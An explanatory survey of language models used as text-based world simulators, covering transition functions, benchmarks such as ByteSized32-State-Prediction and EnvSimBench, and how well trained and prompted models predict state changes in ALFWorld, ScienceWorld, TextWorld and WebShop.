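# Language models as text-based world simulators

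## What it means for a language model to simulate a world

A text-based world simulator takes a description of a situation and an action, and returns a description of what happens next. Text adventure games have worked this way for decades. The program stores where every object is, and rules in its code determine what each command does. A large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, can do a similar job without anyone writing the rules. If a prompt describes a kitchen with a cup in the sink and says that the player turns on the tap, the model will probably write that water fills the cup.

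One practical reason to use a language model as a simulator is that building a simulated environment by hand can take a team of experts weeks or months, as Wang, Todd and colleagues point out in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024). Developers now train models specifically for simulation. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes models that learned from more than ten million recorded interactions to predict what a terminal, a web page or a phone would display after each command, so that other AI systems can practise on these predictions instead of the real software.

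AI Dungeon was an early example that many people played. Nick Walton, an undergraduate at Brigham Young University, built it at a hackathon in 2019 on top of GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, and within a year it had more than a million players. After a redesign that November and December, players could type any command and the model wrote what followed. *2019: A.I. Dungeon*, a history of the game, explains that it lacked the record of characters, locations and inventory that an ordinary game keeps. Its world existed only in generated text. The program added recent exchanges (eventually the last eight) before each new request, along with any facts the player had pinned. Once the exchanges mentioning a sword were no longer included, the program had no record of who was carrying it unless the player had pinned that fact. Game Developer noted that the game occasionally lost track of a situation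 over several turns.

Walton's company, Latitude, has since moved the record of the game's state out of the language model. According to its *Voyage Launches the First AI-Native RPG Platform, Signaling the Future of Gaming* (2026), a deterministic engine now tracks health, inventory and geography "so the AI can't hallucinate them away".

A language model can act as the simulator itself, or it can write a program that does the simulating. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes the two by where the change of state is computed. If the model is the simulator, its own forward pass (one run of the input through the network) produces "the cup is full". If it writes the simulator instead, it produces a function that fills any cup standing under a running tap, and a Python interpreter runs that function to compute each change. *Code World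 Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach and colleagues, 2025) uses the second approach for board and card games. A language model turned the rules into Python, and a search algorithm then used the program to choose moves.

From here on, only the first arrangement counts as simulation by the language model. This includes a model that predicts, line by line, what an existing program will do, because the program is the world being simulated and the model still has to work out each step itself.

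### States, actions and transitions

A *state* is a full description of the simulated world at one moment: its objects, their properties and their relations. In the kitchen, the tap is off, the cup is in the sink, the cup is empty, the drawer is closed and a spoon lies in the drawer. For a running program, the state is the set of variables and their values. An *action* is whatever the player or agent does, such as turning on the tap. A *transition* is the change from one state to the next after an action. Wang and colleagues write the rule behind all transitions as a function:

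T: S × A → S

S is the set of all possible states, A is the set of actions, and S × A is the set of all state-action pairs. T takes one such pair and returns the next state. Given the kitchen above and the action "turn on the tap", T returns a kitchen in which the tap is on, the cup is full and everything else is unchanged. If the outcome is partly random, T returns a probability distribution over next states. Simulating the world means computing T, or approximating it well enough for the purpose at hand.

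The tap example hides two changes. The tap goes from off to on because the player turned it; that change is *action-driven*. The cup fills because water runs into things that stand under a running tap, although nobody touched the cup; that one is *environment-driven*. The example comes from Wang and colleagues, who split the function accordingly:

s′ = F_act(s, a), then s_next = F_env(s′)

In the intermediate state s′, the tap is on but the cup is still empty. A model that stops there has simulated the direct effect of the command but not the water filling the cup. A tester who scores only the final state can't distinguish this failure from any other.

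A transition is *dynamic* if the true state changes and *static* if it stays the same, as when the player turns on a tap that is already running into a full cup. A test should include static cases to catch simulators that invent changes. But these cases are easy to get right, because a model that always answered "nothing happens" would score perfectly on them.

### What the text leaves out

Players rarely see the whole state. An *observation* is the part of it that the environment reports in text, such as "You see a sink with a cup in it. There is a closed drawer." This observation leaves out the spoon in the drawer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), who tested language models in five text environments, give a similar example from ALFWorld, a simulated household in text, where the contents of a closed drawer go unmentioned but matter as soon as somebody opens it. General knowledge about kitchens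 is not enough to determine whether this particular drawer holds a spoon.

The standard formal name for such a world is a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, so that the earlier past makes no further difference. "Partially observable" means that the agent has to infer the current state from its history of observations and actions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives the textbook way of doing this when the rules of the world are known:

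p(s_t | h_t) ∝ p(o_t | s_t) · p(s_t | h_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

Here h_t is the history up to time t, o_t the newest observation and a_{t−1} the last action. The right-hand factor is the probability of each state before the new observation, and the other factor weights each state by how well it fits that observation. Suppose there was a 70% chance that the drawer held a spoon and a 30% chance that it was empty. If the player opens it and the text mentions a spoon, the probability that it was empty drops to zero. If the player had put the spoon there ten turns ago and closed the drawer, its location would be known from the history even though the current observation omits it.

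A language model receives its history as text, and nobody has programmed this update into it. Experiments are needed to determine whether the network does something equivalent.

Language models can be tested as simulators in two quite different ways. Wang and colleagues give the model the complete state as a structured list and ask for the next state. *Qwen-AgentWorld* instead defines the task as predicting the next observation from the interaction history, the current action and a prompt that may describe the starting conditions. A mistake in the first test concerns the transition function T, but in the second the model may have applied T correctly to a wrong guess about something it wasn't shown, such as the state of the drawer. A tester therefore has reason to check whether the text determined the right answer before counting such a mistake as an error of simulation.

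### Scoring one step and many

In *single-step prediction*, the model receives the true state (or the true history) and one action and predicts what comes next. The tester supplies the true state or history again for each new prediction, so mistakes never carry over.

The usual score is *exact match*, which counts a prediction as right only if all of it agrees with the true answer. "Tap on, cup empty, drawer closed, spoon in drawer" gets most of the kitchen right but scores zero. This is harsh, but even one wrong property makes it a different world. Exact match can also reject correct predictions. "Water fills the cup" and "the cup is now full of water" describe the same state but don't match. Li and colleagues therefore treat their exact-match scores in TextWorld, another of the five environments, as a lower bound. Structured lists mostly avoid this problem, which is one reason to prefer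 them over free prose.

A *rollout* is a chain of predictions in which each step builds on the model's own earlier predictions, so one error can cause others. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that the cup stays empty after the player turns on the tap. The player then pours the cup over a plant, and the model predicts that the plant stays dry, which is consistent with the empty cup but wrong. If each step is correct with probability 0.9, independently of the others, a ten-step rollout is free of errors with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. This is a rough guide at best, because real errors aren't independent, and some never matter, since nobody touches the object again.

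In *Agentic World Modeling*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reserve the word "simulator" for systems whose rollouts stay coherent, obey the laws of the domain and respond properly when the actions change. A model may write a fluent, coherent story and still fail the last condition. For example, if it describes water filling a cup whether or not anyone touches the tap, it isn't simulating the kitchen.

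*Teacher forcing* means replacing part of a model's earlier output with the correct text, in this case to measure one kind of error alone. The term comes from a method of training neural networks in which the correct previous values replace the network's own. *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) uses it to test a model from Copet and colleagues (2025) that simulates a running program by writing out each command and then the resulting state. If the model writes a wrong command, every later state can be wrong even if the model correctly updates the state for each command it wrote. Rahmani therefore inserts the correct command at each step and scores only the state, so any remaining errors are errors in tracking the state.

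### What happens inside the network

A language model splits its input text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. These vectors are called *activations* or hidden states. Any information the model has computed about the cup by a given layer must be encoded in the activations there, though no single number has to represent "full".

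The model uses its last layer's activations to compute *logits*, one score for each token it could write next. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the results turns them into probabilities. If the text so far is "the cup is now", and "full" has a logit 2 higher than "empty", then "full" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable. If the model samples tokens according to these probabilities, it will still sometimes write "empty". A written answer therefore carries less information than the logits, because it doesn't show how probable each token was.

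A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a fact from a model's activations. To build one for the cup, a researcher runs the model on many kitchen descriptions, saves the activations, labels each case "full" or "empty", and fits a simple function that separates the two. If the probe also works on descriptions that weren't used to fit it, the activations carry information about the cup. To test whether the model uses that information, researchers perform an *intervention*, in which they change the activations and check whether the output changes as predicted.

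### Predicting, acting and encoding

People often confuse three questions: whether the model predicts the next state, whether it chooses good actions, and whether its activations encode the state. The kitchen example shows how the answer to any one of these can be yes while the answer to the other two is no.

A language model might learn a shortcut of writing that a cup fills whenever the text mentions a cup and somebody turns on a tap. If it is tested only on kitchens where the cup is in the sink, all its predictions will be right. Its activations need not encode where the cup is, because the shortcut doesn't depend on the cup's location. But if the same model is asked to fill a cup that is on the counter, it will turn on the tap without moving the cup, and the cup will stay empty.

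A model can also choose good actions without simulating the world. If it is trained to copy recorded players, it may learn to turn on the tap whenever the task is to fill something, and it will succeed wherever the cup is already in place. That training doesn't teach it to describe the kitchen afterwards or to track whether the cup is full. Quanta Magazine reported a real example in 2025. Researchers from Harvard and MIT found that a language model could give nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan without a coherent map of the street network. When they blocked 1% of the streets, its performance collapsed.

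In the remaining case, a probe can reliably read "full" from the model's activations, but the model writes that the cup is empty and then describes the tap being turned on again. Perhaps the prompt repeated the phrase "empty cup" several times, and the logits favor that phrase.

These kitchens are invented, but measurements show the same gap between predicting and acting. Li and colleagues found that, with three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini predicted the next step in ALFWorld correctly 63.8% of the time and GPT-5 67.1%. As agents in the same simulated household, GPT-4o-mini solved 7.7% of the tasks and GPT-5 solved 91%. In SciWorld, a text environment built around simple science tasks, GPT-4o-mini predicted better than GPT-5 (56.3% against 49.4%) but did much worse as an agent (12.6% against 68.2%). Part of this may be an artefact of exact match, which can mark a prediction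 wrong because of its wording. An agent also has an advantage over a predictor, since it sees the environment's real response after each move and can correct false expectations. Even so, nobody could have ranked these two models as agents from their prediction scores.

Simulators written as code have a similar problem. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports that accuracy on randomly chosen play does not guarantee that a simulator is good enough to play well with. This may be because random play seldom triggers some of the rules that can decide a game.

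A serious counterargument is a proof by Richens and colleagues (2025), cited by the Qwen Team, that any agent able to generalise across a sufficiently broad range of tasks must have learned a model of its world. The shortcuts described above do depend on narrow tests, and they stop working if the cup is moved to the counter often enough. But the proof doesn't guarantee that a simple probe will find the agent's model, or that the agent will write out the model's contents correctly when asked. Answering the three questions for a particular system on a particular test still takes three separate measurements.

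### Two senses of "world model"

Much of the confusion comes from the phrase *world model*, which has no agreed definition. It can mean a system that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. The survey by Li and colleagues uses it this way for text, and a language model can be a world model in this sense regardless of how it works internally. The phrase can also mean a structure within a network. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory describes a related split between models built for prediction and models built for understanding, and notes that either can fail where the other succeeds. For example, a video generator may produce realistic futures but lose track of hidden parts of the state.

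Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) define the internal sense precisely in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. For example, a person can look at a cup in a real kitchen and label it "full" or "empty". Someone can also describe the kitchen in text, feed the text to the network and get a label by applying a simple function, such as a probe, to the activations. If the two methods agree, the network contains a model of the cup's fullness, provided that an equally simple function can't read the label straight from the input. This condition keeps the definition from being trivial, because if the prompt already contains "the cup is full", finding that fact in the activations shows very little.

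Their definition is stricter than the predictive one in one way and looser in another. Perfect accuracy isn't enough, because a program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and it seems unhelpful to call that a model of the game. But the definition doesn't require the ability to work out the results of actions. A network could encode that the tap is off and the cup is empty without computing what happens when somebody turns the tap.

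In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell describes a scale from the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas that adds intermediate levels between these senses. It ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer. A lookup table contains only stored answers. A map shows where things are. An orrery, a clockwork model of the planets, can also be run forward in time. A full simulator can also be used to predict the effects of changes nobody has made yet, such as what would happen in the kitchen if the cup had a hole in it.

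A tester who has only the model's text can't see directly whether a lookup table or a simulator produced it, because both can write that the cup is full. A model that writes "empty" may lack the fact, or it may represent the fact but fail to express it. What can the tester then conclude about what the model represents from a right or wrong prediction?

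## Measuring single-step predictions in text games

A wrong prediction is easiest to interpret when the model has everything it needs to answer correctly. ByteSized32-State-Prediction, the benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in June 2024, comes close to this. It tests a single step and puts the full game state in the prompt, so errors can't come from hidden parts of the state or from the model's own earlier mistakes. In most conditions, the prompt also includes the game's rules.

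### How the test cases came about

The starting point was ByteSized32, a collection of 32 text games written by people to simulate scientific or commonsense concepts. In one the player washes dishes, and in others the player mixes paint or takes a photograph. Each game is a Python program, so running it gives the correct next state. Wang and colleagues turned the collection into a benchmark in four steps:

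1. They modified each game to write out its state as JSON, a standard text format for structured data. The games record the state before the action, after the action's direct effects, and again after the environment's own rules have run.
2. They set one game aside to supply worked examples for the prompts, which left 31.
3. They played each game along its known winning path and, at every step, also recorded what each other valid action would have done. This produced 76,369 transitions, or about 2,460 per game.
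4. For each action verb in a game, such as "take" or "cook", they drew ten dynamic and ten static transitions at random, or as many as existed. The result was a test set of 2,954 cases.

The third step keeps every state close to a sensible playthrough, so the test never includes the odd situations a player reaches by wandering for fifty moves. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how a model would handle them. The fourth step stops a few common verbs from dominating the test.

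A state lists about ten objects on average. Each object has an ID number, a type, properties such as whether it is open or dirty, and a list of what it contains. The player is an object too, and its contents are the inventory. When the player puts a plate in a mug, the model must remove the plate from the player's list and add it to the mug's. If the model only adds it to the mug's list, the plate is in two places at once, and the prediction gets no credit under exact match.

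The prompt can also include rules that explain what each action does, what each property means and how the player scores. The rule for "put", for example, requires an open container as the target and a movable object that the player is already carrying. Wang and colleagues prepared one version of the prompt with rules written by a human expert, one with rules that GPT-4 wrote after reading the game's code, and one with no rules.

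### Three predictions, two output formats

Because the games record the intermediate state, Wang and colleagues could test action-driven and environment-driven changes separately. In the environment-driven test, the model receives the true intermediate state, for instance a running tap above a cup that is still empty, and predicts what happens next, so an error about the tap can't affect the prediction about the cup. In a separate test of *game progress*, the model receives the true states before and after the action and predicts the score, whether the game is over and whether the player has won. Finally, the model predicts the whole transition at once.

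A transition can be dynamic in one of these tests and static in another. When the player picks up an apple and nothing else happens, the action-driven part is dynamic and the environment-driven part is static.

For every test except game progress, Wang and colleagues tried two output formats. In *full-state prediction*, the model writes out the entire next state, including objects that did not change. In *state-difference prediction*, it lists only new, changed, or removed objects and any change in the score. For the plate and the mug, the difference has two entries. If nothing changed, the lists are empty.

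### What GPT-4 got right in 2024

The main results are for a January 2024 version of GPT-4, which is long out of date. The table gives its accuracy in percent, which Wang and colleagues averaged over the games.

| Rules | Cases | Whole transition: full | Whole: difference | Action-driven: full | Action-driven: difference | Environment-driven: full | Environment-driven: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
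| By GPT-4 | dynamic | 59.0 | 59.5 | 76.1 | 75.2 | 44.1 | 49.7 |
| By GPT-4 | static | 62.8 | 72.2 | 73.0 | 89.5 | 61.9 | 93.8 |
| By a human | dynamic | 59.9 | 51.6 | 77.1 | 68.4 | 38.6 | 22.2 |
| By a human | static | 63.5 | 73.9 | 77.5 | 90.2 | 73.8 | 92.3 |
| None | dynamic | 54.1 | 52.2 | 70.8 | 67.7 | 24.4 | 22.3 |
| None | static | 56.6 | 70.4 | 65.3 | 84.6 | 73.0 | 91.7 |

On dynamic cases, GPT-4's best scores were 59.9% for whole transitions, 77.1% for action-driven changes and 49.7% for environment-driven changes. These scores come from different conditions, so they understate the gap between action-driven and environment-driven changes. With human-written rules and full-state output, where GPT-4 did best on action-driven changes, it predicted only 38.6% of environment-driven ones. It probably scored higher on whole transitions than on environment-driven changes because many whole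 transitions involve only an action-driven change, like picking up the apple.

The output format had a large effect on static cases. With rules written by GPT-4, accuracy on static environment-driven steps rose from 61.9% to 93.8% when the model could answer with empty lists instead of reproducing about ten objects exactly. So a good part of the full-state errors on these steps had little to do with misunderstanding the game. But copying errors can't explain all the failures, because even with difference output, GPT-4 failed on more than a quarter of static whole transitions. It didn't have to copy the unchanged objects there, so each failure must have been either a malformed answer or a report of a change that never happened.

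Wang and colleagues concluded that full-state output works better for dynamic cases. They suggested that the difference format makes the answer more complicated to write, and that GPT-4 gained little from the shorter format because it could already produce well-formed states. Full-state output did score higher with human-written rules (59.9% against 51.6%), but with rules written by GPT-4, the difference format was slightly ahead on whole transitions and almost six points ahead on environment-driven ones. A tester probably has to try both. The survey by Li and colleagues suggests choosing by size as a rule of thumb, with full states for compact worlds such as text games and differences for web pages, which can run to thousands of tokens even when a click changes only a handful of elements.

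Wang and colleagues also sorted the errors by the property that should have changed, and separated properties that GPT-4 set to a wrong value from those it left unchanged. GPT-4 handled most simple yes-or-no properties well. Its errors clustered in temperatures, in timers such as the number of steps a food has spent above its safe temperature, and in camera settings such as aperture and focus. It also struggled with one yes-or-no property, whether a light bulb is on, because the answer depends on how the circuit is wired. Many of the properties it struggled with require arithmetic or specific knowledge.

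The same breakdown showed that GPT-4 updated some environment-driven properties correctly when asked about the environment alone, but left them unchanged when asked to predict the whole transition. A tester who sees only the whole-transition prediction could wrongly conclude that the model can't apply the underlying rules.

Game progress was easier to predict. GPT-4 got 92.1% right with rules that GPT-4 had written, 81.8% with human-written rules and 61.5% with no rules. The low accuracy without rules is weak evidence of a flaw in the model. In the dishwashing game, the player gains a point for each dish cleaned and loses one for each dish made dirty, and nobody could be sure of that without being told.

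### Why a copier can look like a simulator

Suppose a test has 60 static cases and 40 dynamic ones. A program that ignores the action and returns the old state gets every static case right and every dynamic case wrong, so its overall accuracy is 60% even though it never predicts a change.

Now compare it with a model that gets 55% of the static cases and 65% of the dynamic cases right:

0.60 × 55% + 0.40 × 65% = 59%

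The copier scores one point higher than the model, although only the model simulates anything. If the tester draws a sample with 85 static cases, the copier's score rises to 85% and the model's falls to 56.5%, even though neither program has changed. An overall score is therefore hard to interpret without the mix of cases, and separate scores for the two kinds of case are better still.

Partial credit makes this problem worse. If a state has 60 property values and an action changes two of them, the copier gets 58 out of 60 right, or 97%, even on a dynamic case. A tester who gives partial credit should at least separately score the properties that were supposed to change.

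Real models can come close to just copying the previous state. When given human-written rules and asked to output only the state differences, GPT-3.5 correctly predicted 74.2% of static environment-driven steps but 0.4% of dynamic ones, in which the state changes. Averaging the two to about 37% would obscure the fact that it almost never correctly predicted the changes made by the environment.

GPT-4 was a much better simulator than a copier, which just repeats the previous state, but it was worse at recognising when nothing had changed. It never scored above 73.9% on static whole transitions, where copying is always correct and the copier therefore scores 100%.

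### Did people do better?

Wang and colleagues report that people scored 80% on a sample of these cases and GPT-4 scored 49%. The way they chose the sample makes it difficult to interpret this as a 31-point lead for humans.

The comparison with human annotators used the five games on which GPT-4 had done worst at predicting action-driven changes. Each game contributed 20 transitions, with the aim of including ten that GPT-4 had got right and ten it had got wrong, and of balancing dynamic and static cases in both groups. The sampling therefore largely fixed GPT-4's score at about 50% in advance. The annotators were four of the paper's authors, working with the human-written rules, so they weren't typical newcomers to these games.

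It isn't certain which task the annotators did. Wang and colleagues say in the main text that they predicted the action-driven changes, but in the caption of the results table that they predicted the complete transition. The main text fits better with how Wang and colleagues picked the games. If the annotators predicted only action-driven changes, the study has no human score for environment-driven changes, where GPT-4 was weakest.

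There is also a discrepancy in the averages. The table lists the five games by the size of the human lead:

| Game | GPT-4 | People | Human lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a photo | 0% | 83% | 83 |
| Setting the temperature of a bath | 60% | 99% | 39 |
| Searching with a metal detector | 50% | 86% | 36 |
| Mixing paint | 50% | 85% | 35 |
| Clean energy | 35% | 50% | 15 |

Across all five games, people averaged 81% accuracy and GPT-4 averaged 39%. The published averages of 80% and 49% can be reproduced only by leaving out the photo game, where GPT-4 failed on every sampled case.

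On the published averages, people solved 80% of the sample and GPT-4 solved 49%. Even if people solved every case that GPT-4 solved, the other 31% must come from the 51% that GPT-4 failed. People therefore solved at least 31/51, or about 61%, of GPT-4's failures, so most of those cases were solvable from the state and the rules, at least for people who knew the games well. But the study doesn't give a human score for the whole benchmark. Across all 31 games, GPT-4 predicted about 77% of action-driven changes correctly in the same format, and nobody measured people on that set. People also scored 50% on the clean-energy game, so writing out a full state by hand isn't trivial.

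### Training a small model on the same games

GPT-4 had to rely on the prompt. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *RLVR-World*, asked how far a small model could get by training on the benchmark's transitions. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, and gave it the human-written rules and the difference format. Before training, it got 0.08% of changed cases right. (They call dynamic cases "changed" and static ones "unchanged".)

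They first had a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, work through a set of changed cases, kept 4,237 responses with correct answers, and trained the small model to imitate them. This step is called supervised fine-tuning. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and a program scores them against the true next state. For each case the model wrote five answers, and the training method compared each answer's reward R_i with the rest of its group:

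A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive A_i more probable and answers with a negative A_i less probable. If the reward is 1 for a completely correct prediction and 0 otherwise, one correct answer among five gives a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so A_i is +2 for the correct answer and −0.5 for each wrong one. If all five are wrong, they have the same reward and the model learns nothing from comparing them. At 0.08% accuracy, all five would have been wrong in nearly every changed case, so the imitation step had to come first.

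Wu and colleagues also tried a reward with partial credit:

R = 0.1 × (accuracy on all properties) + 1 × (accuracy on properties that should change) + 0.2 × (1 if everything is correct)

The large weight on changed properties addresses the copying problem, because a model that copies the previous state would score almost nothing on a changed case. The researchers also had to reduce the share of unchanged transitions in the training data, which was more than 85%. Adding unchanged cases back improved the score on unchanged cases and lowered it on changed ones.

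| Model | Unchanged | Changed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.98% | 0.08% | 7.11% |
| After imitation | 38.88% | 24.21% | 32.87% |
| Then all-or-nothing reward | 73.57% | 33.14% | 57.01% |
| Then partial-credit reward | 83.66% | 33.80% | 63.24% |
| GPT-4, from Wang and colleagues | 73.90% | 51.60% | 64.76% |

Wu and colleagues write that the trained model rivals GPT-4's overall performance but falls short on cases where the state changes. The overall scores deserve less weight than this comparison suggests. They imply that the state stays the same in about 59% of the test cases, so a program that always copied the previous state would score about 59% overall. That is higher than the score of the model trained with the all-or-nothing reward, and only four points below the best trained model and six below GPT-4.

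Most of the gain from reinforcement learning also came from unchanged cases. With partial credit, accuracy rose by 45 points on those cases and by fewer than ten on changed ones. Some of this gain probably came from correcting a gap in the imitation data, which contained thousands of changed cases but none in which the right answer was "no change". The GPT-4 row shows results for the difference format with human-written rules. GPT-4 did better with full-state output, reaching 59.9% on dynamic cases, 26 points above the best trained model.

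Wu and colleagues do not describe any held-out games, so their scores may partly reflect rules learned during training that would not help the model in a new game. *HyperWorld* (2026) provides some evidence on this from TextWorld, a program that generates text games. Small models trained on 300 generated games predicted the exact difference in 71% to 73% of transitions from 40 unseen games. However, about a third of the transitions in that data involved impossible actions, and unseen games from the same generator differ more in their maps and objects than in their rules.

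### What is known about models from 2026

A search in December 2026 found no published score for a 2026 model on ByteSized32-State-Prediction. Li and colleagues' survey still cites the 2024 results for the benchmark. Newer papers that mention "ByteSized32" can be referring to a different task. *Agent2World* (2025) and *ByteSized32Refactored* (2025) both test whether models can write the games as Python programs, which doesn't directly measure how well the models predict the next state themselves.

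The closest recent counterpart is *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models on 400 calls to software tools, such as a booking system or a login service. As in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the model receives the true state and predicts what changes after one step. *EnvSimBench* also provides the code that implements the call. All seven models predicted the state correctly for 99% to 100% of calls that changed nothing, but for only 10% to 23% of calls that changed something. A quarter of the calls changed nothing, so a model that always copied the previous state would score 25% overall. The seven models scored between 32.5% and 42.3%.

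These figures probably understate what the models could do. Liu and colleagues ran them in non-thinking mode, without the long reasoning that current models normally use on hard problems. Some correct states also contain a timestamp from the computer's clock, which no model could work out from the prompt. Accuracy was between 36% and 72% with one change and 4% or less with five, but more changes don't always make a prediction harder. Models often succeeded at blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar, because all ten changes follow the same pattern.

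Liu and colleagues scored the tool's text response separately from the state, which exposed errors that a test of the response alone would miss. On calls that required three or more state changes, four of the models still got the response exactly right in 50% to 64% of the cases where they predicted the wrong state. An agent reading "payment recorded" would have no sign that the simulated account was wrong.

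*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tests 20 models, including models from the second half of 2026, on 1,632 single-step tasks from code, business software, games, mathematics and science, and dialogue. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 49.57% of the tasks. The average success rate across all models was 43.5% when the action changed no state, about 27% when it changed only objects it named, and 5.1% when it also changed objects it didn't name, such as a cup that fills when somebody turns on the tap. GPT-6 Astra solved 34% of the tasks in this last group, and the next best model solved 8%.

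The much stronger models may show this result for reasons other than the old weakness with environment-driven changes. Nearly all the tasks in the hardest group are long artificial audits, in which one wrong value anywhere fails the whole answer. Copying also doesn't help much on the static tasks, because the model still has to write what the system returns. Most importantly, the model receives the history of the interaction and has to reconstruct the current state itself. In one audit, the outcome depended on a number that earlier actions had set or changed 49 times without displaying it. GPT-6 Astra worked out the correct value, 89. Grok 4.6 got 262, then applied every rule correctly to that wrong number.

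## Simulating households and other environments over many steps

A model that simulates a whole environment receives the true state or history only at the start. An agent sends a command, the model writes what the agent would see, and the agent uses that text to choose its next command. After a few turns, the model has written every reply in the history.

Researchers need a real environment to check such a simulator against. ALFWorld, the simulated household, is a common choice. An agent moves between numbered pieces of furniture, opens them, and picks up, cleans, heats or cools what it finds. One task is to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine. ScienceWorld (or SciWorld) is a house with a workshop, a greenhouse and a foundry, where an agent might have to measure the melting point of tin. TextWorld generates small adventure games with keys and locked doors. WebShop imitates an online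 store, using real product data, and the agent has to buy an item that fits a customer's request.

### Training a simulator on recorded games

In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues treat the simulator as a function from the text so far to the next reply:

W: (o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₙ₋₁, oₙ₋₁, aₙ) → (oₙ, rₙ)

Here o₀ is the opening description, each a is a command, each later o is a reply, and rₙ is 1 if the last command completed the task and 0 otherwise. The replies are observations, though Li and colleagues call them states.

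In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the simulator also receives a description of the starting state that the agent never sees. It includes details such as which closed cabinet contains a dish sponge. TextWorld doesn't provide such a description, and WebShop is too open-ended for one.

For training data, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o play as the agent for up to 50 turns per game. They recorded 40,000 games each in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextWorld and 70,000 in WebShop, including failed ones. They then fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict each reply from the true history. For comparison, they prompted seven general-purpose models, with and without three worked examples. A prediction counted as correct only if both the reply and the success flag matched exactly.

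The table gives the single-step scores, in percent, of the Qwen model and four of the prompted models. For the prompted models, the first number is the score without examples and the second is the score with three examples.

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.2 → 63.8 | 40.7 → 56.3 | 0.4 → 11.4 | 56.6 → 61.9 |
| GPT-5 | 35.1 → 67.1 | 13.1 → 49.4 | 9.2 → 44.3 | 46.1 → 65.9 |
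| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0 → 61.9 | 44.8 → 61.2 | 3.5 → 40.4 | 57.6 → 66.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.7 → 77.0 | 56.8 → 73.1 | 17.7 → 49.1 | 58.8 → 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 99.9 | 98.6 | 70.6 | 79.1 |

The fine-tuned Llama model scored within two points of the Qwen model in every environment. In ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextWorld, accuracy levelled off at about 20,000 recorded games, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters was nearly as good as one with 7 billion. WebShop needed more data and larger models, probably because simulating a store requires information about its products. In one example, the simulator's first search result matched the real store's, including the product code and the price of $43.59. The prompt contained no catalogue, so the simulator must have learned the product from its training data.

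The fifth environment, StableToolBench, consists of single calls to software tools, which can return information the model has no way of knowing. When asked for the codes of Japanese banks, the simulator invented a "Mukamal Bank" with the code 01234567. Fine-tuned models matched the real response 49% of the time, and every prompted model scored zero.

### What three examples taught GPT-5

Without examples, GPT-5 had the lowest ALFWorld score of the seven prompted models, ten points below GPT-4o-mini. With three examples, its score rose by 32 points. The examples can't have taught it much about kitchens, and it is unclear what GPT-5 did learn from them.

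Wording must be part of the explanation, because exact match rejects paraphrases. ALFWorld builds its replies from fixed templates, such as "You arrive at bed 1", followed by a list of what is on the bed. TextWorld's phrasing varies more, which makes an exact match harder. In one game, the real reply to examining a door began "it is what it is, a wooden door", while the fine-tuned simulator wrote that the door looked well-built, although the state of the game was the same.

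Examples can also reveal rules of the program that don't apply in real households. In one ALFWorld game, the agent typed "pick up pillow 1" while standing at the bed, and the reply was "Nothing happens", because the program only accepts "take pillow 1 from bed 1". A person who had never used ALFWorld would also expect the first command to work, but predicting that it works is still a simulation error, because the pillow stays on the bed.

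Li and colleagues interpret the gains as evidence that models can quickly adapt their transition rules, but their scores don't separate this from learning the reply templates. Wording probably explains much of GPT-5's improvement, since the model gained 35 points in TextWorld, where the phrasing varies most. Measuring how much would require rescoring the same predictions by their content. Anyone comparing prompted models should at least show them every type of reply the environment can give.

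### Replaying the agent's actions

To find out whether an agent can use the simulator in place of the environment, Li and colleagues measured three success rates. First, the agent plays in the real environment. Then it plays in the simulator, which also decides whether it has succeeded. Finally, the researchers replay the commands from the simulated games in the real environment, where the agent can no longer react to what happens. The *consistency ratio* compares the last rate with the first:

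consistency ratio = success rate of replayed commands / success rate of the agent acting directly

If an agent solves 60% of the tasks directly and its replayed commands solve 54%, the ratio is 0.9. The table gives averages over seven agents, with the fine-tuned Qwen model as the simulator.

| Environment | Acting directly | In the simulator | Replayed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
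| ScienceWorld | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

The ALFWorld result also held in houses that the simulator hadn't seen in training, with ratios of 0.94 for new layouts of familiar rooms and 0.96 for new room types or unfamiliar layouts. This is good evidence that the model learned how the household works rather than just memorising particular houses. In WebShop, the search results were the main problem. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

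The ratio can exceed 1 because its two success rates come from separate games, and an agent may take a better route in the simulator than it took in the real environment. With the Llama simulator, GPT-4o-mini had a ratio of 1.27 in ALFWorld, but its success rate rose only from 7.7% to 9.7%, or about four games in 200.

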